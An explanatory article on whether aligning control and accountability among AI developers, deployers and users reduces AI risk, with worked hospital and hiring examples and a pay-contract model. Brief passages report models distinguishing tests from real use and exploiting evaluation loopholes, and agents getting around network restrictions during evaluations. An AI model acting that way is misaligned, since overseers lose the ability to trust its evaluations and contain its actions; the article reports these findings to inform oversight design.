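# Whether control and accountability mechanisms in AI development and use reduce AI risk

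## What control and accountability mean here

Control–accountability alignment is a theory from management research about how to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does. According to the theory, AI risks fall when the people who build and use AI systems are accountable for the same things they can control, because control gives them the means to prevent harm and accountability gives them a motive.

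The theory comes from *Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026, *Academy of Management Review*). It updates an old principle from aviation and other automated work, that anyone accountable for a machine needs the means to control it. AI makes this principle harder to follow because machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from large datasets, some keep changing as people use them, and even developers often cannot fully explain or predict what the systems will do.

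Grote and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a match between what people control and what they are accountable for. A mismatch occurs when someone is accountable for an outcome they cannot influence, or influences an outcome without being accountable for it. This differs from the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI research, which is the fit between an AI system's goals and human values.

### Control

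If an employer buys software that scores job applications, a recruiter there controls it to the extent that she can understand why it gave an applicant a low score, predict how it will score the next one, and change the outcome, for example by overriding the score. This notion of control comes from psychology, and its parts are called transparency, predictability and influence. Boos and Grote (2012) write in *Designing Controllable Accountabilities of Future Internet of Things Applications* that influence requires tools, resources, time, and enough authority to decide.

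A person can have some of this without the rest. A recruiter who can override the system but has only forty seconds per application has little influence in practice. If she can read a full explanation of every score but her manager forbids departing from the ranking, she understands the system but cannot influence it.

Developers can lack control too. Google's image-recognition software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and the company reportedly responded by blocking the category. Grote and colleagues point out that it remained unclear whether the engineers could not find a more complete solution or the company had not put enough resources into one. The first explanation would mean that the developers lacked control, while the second looks more like a lack of accountability.

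Management scholars also use "control" to mean constraining what other people do so that their conduct serves the organization's goals. This managerial control can increase while control over the AI system decreases. For example, an employer that starts penalizing recruiters for departing from the software's ranking gains control over the recruiters, who lose some of their control over the software. Accountability is itself a tool of managerial control, since making employees answer for their conduct is one of the main ways to steer it. The claim that control and accountability should match is therefore nearly empty unless "control" means understanding, predicting and influencing what the AI system does.

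### Accountability

The theory borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone in practice. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as an employer, a regulator, a court, a professional body, a journalist or, in the widest case, the public.

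Suppose a regulator hears that the scoring software rejects older applicants unusually often. The employer must first explain itself by handing over figures on whom it turned down and giving its reasons for using the software. The regulator then asks questions, such as whether anyone compared scores across age groups before the software went live. Next it judges whether the employer acted acceptably. The employer may then face consequences, such as a fine or an order to stop using the software.

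For Bovens, accountability requires the whole sequence. An employer that publishes a report on its responsible use of AI is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body can call it in and question it. Consulting staff before buying the software is participation, which feeds into a decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences, which can include bad publicity, must be possible but need not be imposed. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries often secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone, and partly because forums can reward as well as blame.

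The theory is that accountability reduces risk mainly because people who expect to answer for harm try to prevent it. An employer that expects the regulator to ask about age groups has a reason to compare them beforehand.

Accountability also depends heavily on who the forum is. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, recalls a finding that the World Bank answers very well to the governments that authorize it and very poorly to the people its decisions affect. Defenders and critics of the Bank can both be right, because they have different forums in mind. Similarly, an employer may answer to its shareholders for the cost of hiring and to nobody for the applicants it wrongly rejects. Lechterman adds that accountability is a way to check whether someone kept to a standard, and that the standard itself has to come from elsewhere. The regulator in the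 example can rely on a rule against age discrimination. Where nobody has agreed how much testing a new AI model needs, a forum can still ask questions but has little basis for judging the answers.

### Visibility, responsibility and liability

Boos and Grote distinguish three kinds of accountability. Visibility is the demand to make one's actions understandable to others who depend on them. For example, the recruiter leaves a readable note of why she rejected someone, so that the colleague who handles complaints can follow her reasoning. Responsibility is the duty to carry out particular tasks, which for the recruiter include checking the scores. Liability means being answerable under laws, regulations or contracts. If a court finds discrimination, her employer will probably have to pay.

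Grote and colleagues expect visibility and responsibility to fall on the same person quite often, and liability to fall on someone else, such as a manager or the firm. They also warn that an actor can reduce visibility by releasing so much information about its conduct that the relevant part becomes harder to find.

They draw this distinction but set it aside to keep their six propositions manageable. The simplification leaves out differences that matter in the recruiter's case. The recruiter may have enough control to leave a readable note, too little to check the scores, and no liability at all, while the firm is liable without ever having looked at an application. Whether control matches accountability in this office depends on which kind of accountability is meant.

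Scholars also disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Lechterman reports that some philosophers think it could, because people can respond to its failures by modifying or deleting it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) objects to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because algorithms are not moral agents and the phrase draws attention away from the people who design, own and operate them. Grote and colleagues hold that humans must be the ones accountable under current law and for the foreseeable future, but they accept that visibility and responsibility may one day pass to AI systems while liability stays with humans.

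### Many hands

So far one employer has answered to one regulator, but the employer did not make the scores. A data provider sold records of past hiring decisions. A model developer trained a general-purpose AI model. A software firm used the records to adapt that model into a tool that scores applications. The employer bought the tool and chose the cut-off, and the recruiter, an employee, read the scores and sent the rejections.

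A well-qualified 58-year-old applicant is now rejected. The records included few older people who had been hired. The model developer did not know that anyone would use its model for hiring. The software firm had tested the tool's average accuracy but not its accuracy by age, the employer had set a high cut-off to save time, and the recruiter saw no reason to doubt a low score. The applicant might have got an interview if any one of them had acted differently, so each can truthfully say that the others contributed to the rejection.

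This is the problem of "many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, have since extended it to machine learning. She pointed out that no one person in a company makes all the decisions, that separate teams and outside suppliers write different parts of a program, that programs depend on other programs, and that hardware faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code. Machine learning adds ready-trained models, which many people have already worked on before another firm builds on them.

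Supply chains that cross company boundaries weaken both control and accountability. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that typically no single actor has overall control. Firms may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A bias in one supplier's service passes to every application that relies on it, and a customer who notices something odd may be unable to trace it to its source. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests two further reasons why firms do not warn each other of risks: suppliers probably keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when components interact, so no supplier could have seen them alone.

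Real supply chains are also far more complex than the one above. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found relationships among about 9,700 organizations in public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. That figure is rough, because it drops to 4,520 without organizations that rarely appear and because public documents omit private deals.

Some actors in the chain still have more power than others. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a few large cloud and AI providers hold key positions in many chains, and that customers depend on these providers much more than the providers depend on any one customer. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that people can address. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control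 and capacity to prevent harm, which is close to Grote and colleagues' view that accountability should match control. European data protection law already contains something similar. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that several parties can be accountable for one chain of data processing, though typically not for stages before or after those they influence.

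### Automation bias

Often the last safeguard is a person whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report on this bias for NASA, distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

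In Skitka's flight simulation, participants watched a set of gauges while an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. Participants made an omission error if they did nothing when a gauge ran into the red and the aid gave no alert. They made a commission error if they responded to a gauge problem that the aid announced, even though the gauge read normal. In the hiring office, the recruiter makes an omission error if she overlooks a forged certificate because the software raised no alert. She makes a commission error if she rejects an applicant whom the software marks as unlicensed, even though a copy of the licence is in the file in front of her.

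Automation bias occurs when people relying on a machine stop using other information they have. Reliance is not a mistake in itself, since a good machine is right most of the time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, also covers automation complacency, a related failing that sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention and affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias also occurs with newer tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

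Automation bias complicates the theory because a job description can't establish whether a person has control. The recruiter may have the explanation, the time and the authority to overrule the software, and still pass its mistakes along.

### Which risks the theory covers

Grote and colleagues define AI risks as the potential negative consequences of using AI. Their examples include biased hiring, faulty medical diagnoses and unfair treatment of employees or customers. They also discuss unsafe operation, such as a self-driving car that speeds. They count stress and reduced well-being among workers as risks too, along with organizations' losses of money or reputation. A mismatch can directly cause these harms to workers and organizations. For example, a recruiter who must answer for scores she can neither understand nor change may suffer for it even if every score is right.

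Including such harms makes the claim broader and somewhat easier to support. A company could reduce its recruiters' stress by giving them more say over the software without making applicants any better off. So evidence that alignment helps workers doesn't show that it also protects the people they use the system on.

The theory concerns whether a system does what its developers and users intend. It takes those intentions as given, so it leaves out systems that people build for harmful purposes. A firm that installs oppressive surveillance software, understands it thoroughly and answers to its owners for the results could have full control and accountability. Grote and colleagues suggest only that developers may become less likely to build malevolent systems if they have to answer for outcomes that users cannot control.

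## How aligning control and accountability is supposed to reduce risk

Grote and colleagues state their theory in six propositions. The central one is that AI risks fall to the extent that control and accountability are aligned. The other five concern how software companies, their customers and the people who work for both might align the two. Grote and colleagues reason from earlier research, report no data of their own, and call on others to test the propositions.

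### From shared information to lower risk

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for lung tumours in chest scans, and a firm offers to build it. The hospital and the firm must decide who can check and overrule the software, and who will be accountable for a missed tumour.

The firm and the hospital could bargain as if there were a fixed total to divide, each trying to keep as much control and take on as little accountability as possible. The firm would keep its model secret and use the contract to make the hospital's radiologists accountable for every diagnosis. The hospital would withhold the patient records that the firm needs to find its own errors. Negotiation researchers call this a distributive strategy. Under an integrative strategy, they look for terms that benefit both. For example, the firm could show radiologists which part of a scan set off an alert. It would give up some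 secrecy, but radiologists who understand the alerts should make fewer mistakes, and the firm would face fewer liability claims.

The causal chain begins with the parties sharing a lot of information and trying to see things from each other's side, which makes integrative negotiation more likely, according to the fifth proposition. Grote and colleagues want this to happen before launch through risk assessments, during trials in controlled settings, and after failures through incident reports. For example, the firm might disclose which scanners produced its training images, and the radiologists might mention that a single doctor reads every scan at night.

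Doctors and engineers can mean different things by a correct diagnosis, so it matters that they understand each other's perspective. Grote and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf on a hospital whose decision-makers struggled to verify how accurate its AI diagnostic tools were. The decision-makers tried to find out how the developers had established the right answers for training and checking the tools, and how that compared with how the hospital made its own diagnoses.

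Getting parties to share information is harder when one is much stronger, because that party can often get its way without disclosing anything. Uber, for instance, has refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers' performance. The sixth proposition is that integrative negotiation becomes more likely, even between very unequal parties, if everyone accepts accountability for AI risks as a norm.

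The fourth proposition is that integrative negotiation in turn makes control–accountability alignment more likely, and the third is that decentralized governance does too. Under decentralized governance, all the parties agree on the rules and enforce them together, whereas under centralized governance the senior managers of one firm set the rules, check that others follow them and deal with each partner separately. For example, the hospital's radiologists, the firm's engineers, the supplier of the training scans and the managers on each side might jointly decide when the software is ready for an update. Grote and colleagues favour decentralized governance for AI because the work is complex and changes quickly, so no single firm has all the relevant knowledge.

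This part of the theory is circular. Grote and colleagues expect decentralized governance to make powerful firms more willing to accept accountability and give up some control, but governance cannot be decentralized until powerful firms give up some control. They respond that such firms may come to see that pure self-interest leaves everyone worse off, including the firms themselves. They attribute this hope to recent conceptual work on stakeholder governance and offer no evidence that large AI companies behave this way.

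The second proposition concerns autonomous adaptivity, the theory's term for how far a system acts and changes without human direction. Control and accountability are more likely to align, on this proposition, if the parties consider autonomous adaptivity early, along with the problems it will create for both. For example, the hospital could first decide that radiologists must stay in charge and accept a simpler tool that they can understand, rather than pick the most capable tool and then work out who can answer for it.

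Grote and colleagues describe how researchers and a public health agency, after long consultation, built a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool on a model that everyone involved could understand, instead of more complex models that were slightly more accurate. So people do sometimes fit a system's capabilities to the people who must answer for it. It is less clear whether this lowered risk. The choice reduced risk only if the agency's staff caught enough errors to make up for the lost accuracy, and Grote and colleagues give no figures on this.

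The other propositions depend on the first. A radiologist is most likely to catch a tumour that the software missed if she can overrule the software and will have to answer for the result. The two kinds of mismatch can have the same cause. In the example, the firm keeps control of its model and uses the contract to pass accountability to the radiologists.

The second, third and fourth propositions each contain two claims, that alignment becomes more likely and that risks fall. Risks could also fall without any change in alignment. Once the firm learns that one doctor reads all the scans at night, it can make the night-time alerts easier to read, and patients will be safer even though everyone controls and answers for the same things as before. So if risks fell after a good negotiation, that would not show that alignment was the cause.

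Grote and colleagues' cases illustrate the propositions but don't test them. As presented, no case compares similar organizations with and without alignment, and some cases can be read in more than one way. For example, restaurant inspectors preferred their own rules of thumb to an AI system's suggestions about which restaurants to inspect. Grote and colleagues take this as a reason for developers and users to learn each other's ways of thinking. But the system's suggestions were more accurate, and the inspectors used their control to ignore them and choose worse targets.

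### Who controls and who answers

Grote and colleagues also set out who should control what, and who should answer for it, at three levels of autonomous adaptivity. They separate a system's outcomes, such as a particular diagnosis, from its functioning, meaning whether the software works as its developers designed it. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers freeze a model when they stop adjusting them.

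| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Programmed by hand, or trained with few parameters | Trained with many parameters, then frozen | Deep neural network that keeps learning from new data |
| Control of outcomes | Users, if they understand the system and make the final decision | Users in part at best; developers in part, by setting conditions of use | Developers in part, by testing and monitoring; users have none |
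| Accountability for outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers |
| Control of functioning | Developers | Developers | Developers in part |
| Accountability for functioning | Developers | Developers | Developers, or else their senior management |
| What senior management answers for | Strengthening the agency of users and developers | On the users' side, preventing misuse of the system; on the developers' side, strengthening developers' agency | Monitoring and feedback systems on both sides |

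Every assignment to users or developers holds only if someone has given them the means of control. The hospital's tool shows how this works.

The simplest version of the tool calculates a risk score from a few facts, such as the size of a spot on the lung, the shape of its edges, and the patient's age and smoking history. The radiologist can see how much each fact adds to the score. If she also has time to study the scan herself, and nobody punishes her for disagreeing with the score, she controls the diagnosis and is accountable for it. The firm's engineers are accountable for the tool's calculations and for making them understandable, and the hospital's managers are accountable for giving her time and authority.

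If the managers allow her one minute per scan, she lacks the conditions for control and should not have to answer for the result. The table does not show who should answer instead, but presumably the managers should, since they failed to provide those conditions.

The firm then replaces the score with a neural network trained on several hundred thousand scans, and stops updating it once it is accurate enough. The radiologist now sees a highlighted spot and a percentage, with only a rough explanation. She still decides about the scans the tool flags, but the tool clears the rest without anyone looking at them. Accountability for missed tumours moves to the engineers. They can limit the risk by specifying, for example, that the tool be used only on adults and only with certain scanners, and the hospital's managers must make sure staff keep to those limits.

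Grote and colleagues illustrate this level with a competition in which teams built conversational software for Amazon's Alexa. Most teams kept the conversations socially acceptable by using scripted rules instead of large language models. Grote and colleagues infer that the teams felt accountable because the organizers had stated the aim of producing engaging conversations. But a stated aim alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense, which also requires a forum that can question the teams.

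At this level, the radiologist also has some control without accountability, because she still decides about the flagged scans but only the engineers are accountable for outcomes. The theory relies on her managers to keep her from misusing that control. Control and accountability would match more closely if she answered for the scans she decides on and the engineers answered for those the tool clears.

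In the most autonomous version, the tool keeps learning from each new scan, so its accuracy can change over time. The radiologist relies on it completely. Even the engineers cannot fully explain or predict it, but they still have partial control. They can test it every day on scans with known diagnoses and set an operating envelope, which limits the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may produce. Grote and colleagues mention a face-recognition system that handles only well-lit photos because its training data contained no others. The hospital's engineers might similarly make the tool reject blurred scans and block it from clearing any spot that has grown since the patient's last visit. They are accountable for outcomes as long as they have the means to test and limit the tool in these ways.

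When the engineers lack control, accountability passes to senior management at the software firm, not the hospital. Suppose the firm's executives want to beat a competitor and release the self-updating version before the engineers have built the daily tests. The engineers then cannot establish even partial control, so the executives answer for how the tool functions. In their text, though not in their table, Grote and colleagues also hold the executives accountable for outcomes in such a case. The reasoning is that executives who expect to answer for the tool will be more likely to set up sound testing and work with independent overseers.

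The executives probably understand the model less than their engineers do, so by the theory's definition they have less control over it in one respect. But they control the release date and the testing budget, so it makes most sense to hold them accountable for those decisions.

According to Grote and colleagues, medical regulation may require users to be in control and accountable, as it currently does. A physician who uses the medium or high version would then answer for diagnoses that the theory assigns to the developers. To match the theory, either regulators could move some accountability to the firm, or hospitals could use only tools that physicians can understand and overrule.

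### What counts as aligned

In this theory, "alignment" can mean either that an actor's accountability equals their control (the match reading) or that both are high (the product reading). Grote and colleagues give no formula, but simple ones show the difference. If C is control and A is accountability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the match reading is 1 − |C − A|, where |C − A| is the size of the gap between them, and the product reading is C × A. The scores below are invented.

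| Actor | C | A | Match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist who understands the tool, can overrule it and must explain her diagnoses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| A night doctor who cannot question the tool and never has to explain its results | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| A firm that controls the tool but has passed accountability to the hospital | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

On the match reading, the night doctor and the radiologist are both perfectly aligned, even though the night doctor has almost no means of catching a missed tumour and almost no reason to try. If alignment reduces risk because control enables people to act and accountability motivates them to, the product reading must be the right one, since control and accountability are each of little use without the other.

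Both readings have support in the literature. Boos and Grote, whose earlier work the theory builds on, use the match reading when they compare what actors answer for with what they can control and look for "misfits". Grote and colleagues also use it when they write that risks fall if actors answer only for what they control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the product reading. It defines control over AI as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, together with accountability for failing to do so. Under this definition, someone who can stop a system but has nothing to lose by leaving it running does not have full control.

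The two readings may explain different harms. The match reading is mainly about whether an arrangement is fair and bearable for the radiologist, while the product reading is mainly about whether it protects the patient. Grote and colleagues cite a finding by Hall and colleagues that accountability causes less stress in people who have more say over their own work. This fits the match reading, because the stress comes from having to answer for more than they can influence. They also cite Lerner and Tetlock's review, which reports that accountability reduces biases in decisions only if people understand those biases. This fits the product reading, because accountability had no benefit where understanding was missing.

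The two scores can also lead to opposite advice. Suppose the hospital starts requiring the night doctor to explain every diagnosis, which raises his accountability from 0.1 to 0.9 but gives him no more control. His match score drops from 1.0 to 0.2, while his product score rises slightly, from 0.01 to 0.09. Or suppose the contract still shields the firm from accountability, but a regulator cuts the firm's control from 0.9 to 0.1. The firm's match score rises to 1.0, although nobody has gained any ability or reason to prevent harm.

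When many actors are involved, the night doctor's low scores may not matter. If the engineers can understand and correct the tool and must answer for it, they can prevent the harm that he cannot. For each way the tool could fail, someone needs enough control and enough accountability. The danger arises when everyone scores low, and Grote and colleagues fear that AI is approaching that situation, with no human having full control over the most autonomous systems. Under the match reading, excusing everyone would be an easy solution, but they reject it and insist that humans must still be held accountable.

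Neither formula accounts for change over time. If the engineers of the self-updating tool have control of 0.3 and accountability of 0.9, their match is 0.4 and their product is 0.27. Cutting their accountability to 0.3 would make the match perfect but lower the product to 0.09. Grote and colleagues instead expect the engineers to build tests and limits that give them more control, because they have to answer for the tool. If their control rises to 0.6, the match improves to 0.7 and the product doubles to 0.54. This is an argument for making people answer for somewhat more than they currently control, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that they should answer only for what they control.

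### Frozen models and today's AI agents

AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, fall between the table's medium and high columns. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) says that agents run on models whose weights, or parameters, are fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards, which puts agents in the medium column. But in their text, Grote and colleagues treat developers' inability to understand and predict a system as typical of the high column, and agents fit that description too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says the behaviour of general-purpose models is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

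An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory software for agents, tested a customer-service agent on 97 banking tasks, four times each. After each attempt, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote itself a rule for next time. Its success rate over the four rounds was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the ratio was 2.6. The weights never changed, and no human edited the rules.

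*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain on 109 tasks in areas such as programming and databases. An agent with frozen weights succeeded 28.8% of the time when it started afresh on each task, and 49.4% when it could consult records of its earlier attempts. It also often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its work. A hospital would want to know if its diagnostic tool had started skipping these steps, and tests done before release would not reveal it. Some recent systems also update their weights while in use, so fewer agents may have frozen weights in future.

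Freezing a model gives developers control only if its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Average accuracy can also hide unpredictable failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If the hospital's tool missed only tumours behind the heart, radiologists could check there, but if it missed the same number at random, they would have to check every scan completely. The same study found that agents' overall reliability barely improved across 24 months of model releases.

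In practice, companies have often treated frozen agents as if they belonged in the high column. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in commercial use ran for at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. That limit is an operating envelope, which works only while the agent stays inside it or someone notices that it has left. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

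The column an agent is placed in affects who is accountable for it. If the agent counts as medium, its engineers supposedly control how it functions and are accountable for it. If it counts as high, the engineers have only partial control, and senior management is accountable when the engineers lack the means for even that. A firm could truthfully describe its agent as frozen and so leave accountability with engineers who cannot predict what it will do. It would be safer to classify agents by how well their developers can predict and correct them, whether or not the weights change.

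Even the high column does not quite fit an agent with a memory, because that column gives users no control. If a hospital's agent stores radiologists' corrections in its memory, those corrections change its later diagnoses, perhaps in ways the radiologists do not foresee. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested can serve many agents and users at once. If hospitals shared such a memory, one radiologist's mistaken correction could affect patients at another hospital, where nobody knows she made it.

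## Whether people should answer only for what they control

The engineers of a diagnostic tool that keeps learning can only partly control it, yet Grote and colleagues want them to answer for its mistakes. Accountants, engineers and philosophers have proposed rules that tie responsibility to control, and strict versions of those rules would excuse the tool's engineers. But some economists and management scholars argue that it can be useful to judge people by things they control only partly or not at all.

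### The controllability principle

Companies often judge managers by the results of the units they run. Under the controllability principle, managers should answer only for costs over which they have some influence. aCOWtancy's *Principle of Controllability*, a text for accounting students, gives the usual reason that managers may lose motivation if they must answer for costs they cannot control. A hospital that followed the principle would judge its head of radiology by the department's overtime but not by the rent that head office negotiated.

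Grote and colleagues draw on Merchant and Otley's review of this literature and apply the principle to conduct as well as costs. They add that research on accountability rarely considers whether the people held accountable have enough control.

"Some influence" is a vague standard. The engineers have some influence over every diagnosis their tool makes, so on a broad reading they answer for all of them. On a narrow reading they answer only for what they largely determine, which might not include any individual diagnosis.

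In *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026) followed an organization that was building the principle that people should answer only for what they control into a new system for measuring performance. The system alternated between narrow and broad readings of the principle and ended up unable to measure performance on complex environmental and societal problems. When many people contribute to an AI harm, a narrow reading could leave nobody answering for it.

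### Ability, authority and responsibility

A 2012 model by Flemisch and colleagues, designed with automated vehicles in mind, is more precise. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply it to AI systems generally. It consists of two limits:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability is having the skill, time and tools to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do. Nobody should have authority over tasks they cannot perform, or responsibility for tasks they have no authority over. Control is actually directing the task. Ability makes this possible and authority permits it, but a person with both may still fail to act.

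Suppose a self-driving car alerts its driver one second before a crash. She has the authority to brake and steer but not the ability to do so in time, so she should not be responsible for the crash. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same problem in a hiring manager who has the final say but only signs off on the software's recommendations. They want responsibility to match ability and authority, so that people in such positions do not become scapegoats.

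Engineers on one European project for automated cars knowingly broke the rule that people should answer only for what they control. Their car could brake by itself in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly, but the driver could still override it, as the law then required. The engineers took more care with ordinary handovers, in which the car gave up control only after signs that the driver had taken over, such as pressure on the steering wheel.

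The two limits protect people from answering for too much, but they also allow a firm with great ability and full authority to have no responsibility, which leaves the public unprotected. The model therefore also requires that those who exert more control carry more responsibility.

The rule could also let people escape responsibility by not paying attention. If the hiring manager never looks at an application, she loses the ability to judge the software's advice, so the rule seems to excuse her.

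### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have approached this problem by looking at what people could control earlier. Much of their work concerns meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its supporters want humans to keep control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

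Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who takes part in an attack by pressing a button whenever a light comes on lacks the information to control the attack. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would still do so in different circumstances. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognized soldiers by a similarly accidental feature would fail the tracking condition even if it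 had never hit a civilian.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap because nobody has both the understanding and the accountability. The product reading of alignment also implies a gap here.

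Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she answers for it because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Likewise, if the hiring manager chose to stop examining applications, she can answer for a wrongful rejection she could no longer spot. If her employer gave her forty seconds for each application, responsibility traces back to the employer instead.

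Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight that their systems will let them do their duty. Pilots cannot inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, who each answer for their own part. Designers must not make the pilots' checks unduly difficult.

Under these conditions, people can answer for outcomes they can no longer influence if they had enough control when it mattered. It is harder to say whose reasons a system should track. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry, but many cases are less clear. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the concept of meaningful human control remains relatively vague and contested in law. Such control also doesn't guarantee good results, since a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack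 may have it fully under control.

### The informativeness principle

Economists approach the question through incentives. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works has to judge by results, which also depend on luck. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) worked out which information the employer should use when setting pay.

The result of the work is x, and the worker's effort is a. The employer sees x but not a, and pays s(x), which depends on the result. The worker's satisfaction from pay is u(s). It rises with pay, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes the worker averse to risk. The satisfaction from one more dollar is u′(s). The probability of result x at effort a is f(x, a), or f for short, and f_a is the rate at which this probability changes as effort increases. In this version, the employer does not mind risk.

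The employer wants the highest average profit, but faces two constraints. The worker must be at least as well off as in another job, and must find it worthwhile to put in effort a. λ (lambda) is the value to the employer of relaxing the first constraint slightly, and μ (mu) is the value of relaxing the second.

Now suppose the employer promises one extra dollar if result x occurs.

1. The average cost of the promise is f, because the employer pays the dollar with probability f.
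2. The promise raises the worker's average satisfaction by u′(s)·f, which makes the job easier to fill. This is worth λ·u′(s)·f to the employer.
3. It changes the worker's gain from additional effort by u′(s)·f_a, which is worth μ·u′(s)·f_a. This amount is negative if effort makes result x less likely.

Under the best contract, the cost equals the total benefit for every result, since otherwise the employer could do better by changing the pay:

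f = λ·u′(s)·f + μ·u′(s)·f_a

Dividing both sides by u′(s)·f gives Holmstrom's condition:

1/u′(s) = λ + μ·f_a/f

The ratio f_a/f is the proportional change in the probability of a result when effort rises a little. It is positive for results that suggest effort and negative for results that suggest neglect. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, and 1/u′(s) grows with pay, so the worker earns more after results that suggest effort.

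Suppose the employer can also observe a second measure, y. The same steps lead to the same condition, except that f is now the probability of x and y together. Pay should depend on y if and only if y changes the ratio f_a/f, in which case using it can make both sides better off. This is the informativeness principle, under which a measure belongs in the contract if it reveals something about effort that the result alone does not, even if the worker has no influence over the measure.

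The principle does not justify blaming people for results that their effort could not have changed. Those results should not affect the incentive part of pay. In Holmstrom's example, a natural disaster destroys a crop, and the farm workers should not be responsible for the loss beyond their normal share of the risk.

### Two firms with the same AI model

A bank and a supermarket chain use the same AI model to score job applicants. The supplier updates it once a year, and one update in five has a hidden flaw. A manager at each firm tests each update before it goes live. An incident occurs when the model wrongly rejects many applicants.

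If the update is sound, the chance of an incident is 5% with a careful manager and 25% with a careless one. If it is flawed, the chances are 60% and 80%. The supermarket's manager is always careful, and the bank wants its own manager to be careful too. These numbers are invented.

The table shows how often each combination would occur in 1,000 years and what the bank should pay its manager in each case. The ratio r is the careless figure divided by the careful one.

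| Where an incident occurs | Careful bank manager | Careless bank manager | r | Pay based on the bank alone | Pay based on both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank only | 86 | 254 | 2.95 | $62,400 | $56,300 |
| Both | 74 | 106 | 1.43 | $62,400 | $89,300 |
| Supermarket only | 86 | 54 | 0.63 | $108,200 | $109,700 |
| Neither | 754 | 586 | 0.78 | $108,200 | $105,800 |

The manager has only two levels of effort, so 1 − r replaces f_a/f. If u(s) is 2√s, with pay in thousands of dollars, then 1/u′(s) is √s. If being careful lowers her satisfaction by 1 unit and another job would give her 19 units, λ is 10. When the bank bases her pay on both firms' results, μ is about 1.28. After an incident at the bank only, √s = 10 + 1.28 × (1 − 2.95), or about 7.5, so her pay is about $56,300. When the bank bases her pay only on its own results, μ is 1.68 and r is 2.25 after any incident at the bank, so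 her pay is $62,400.

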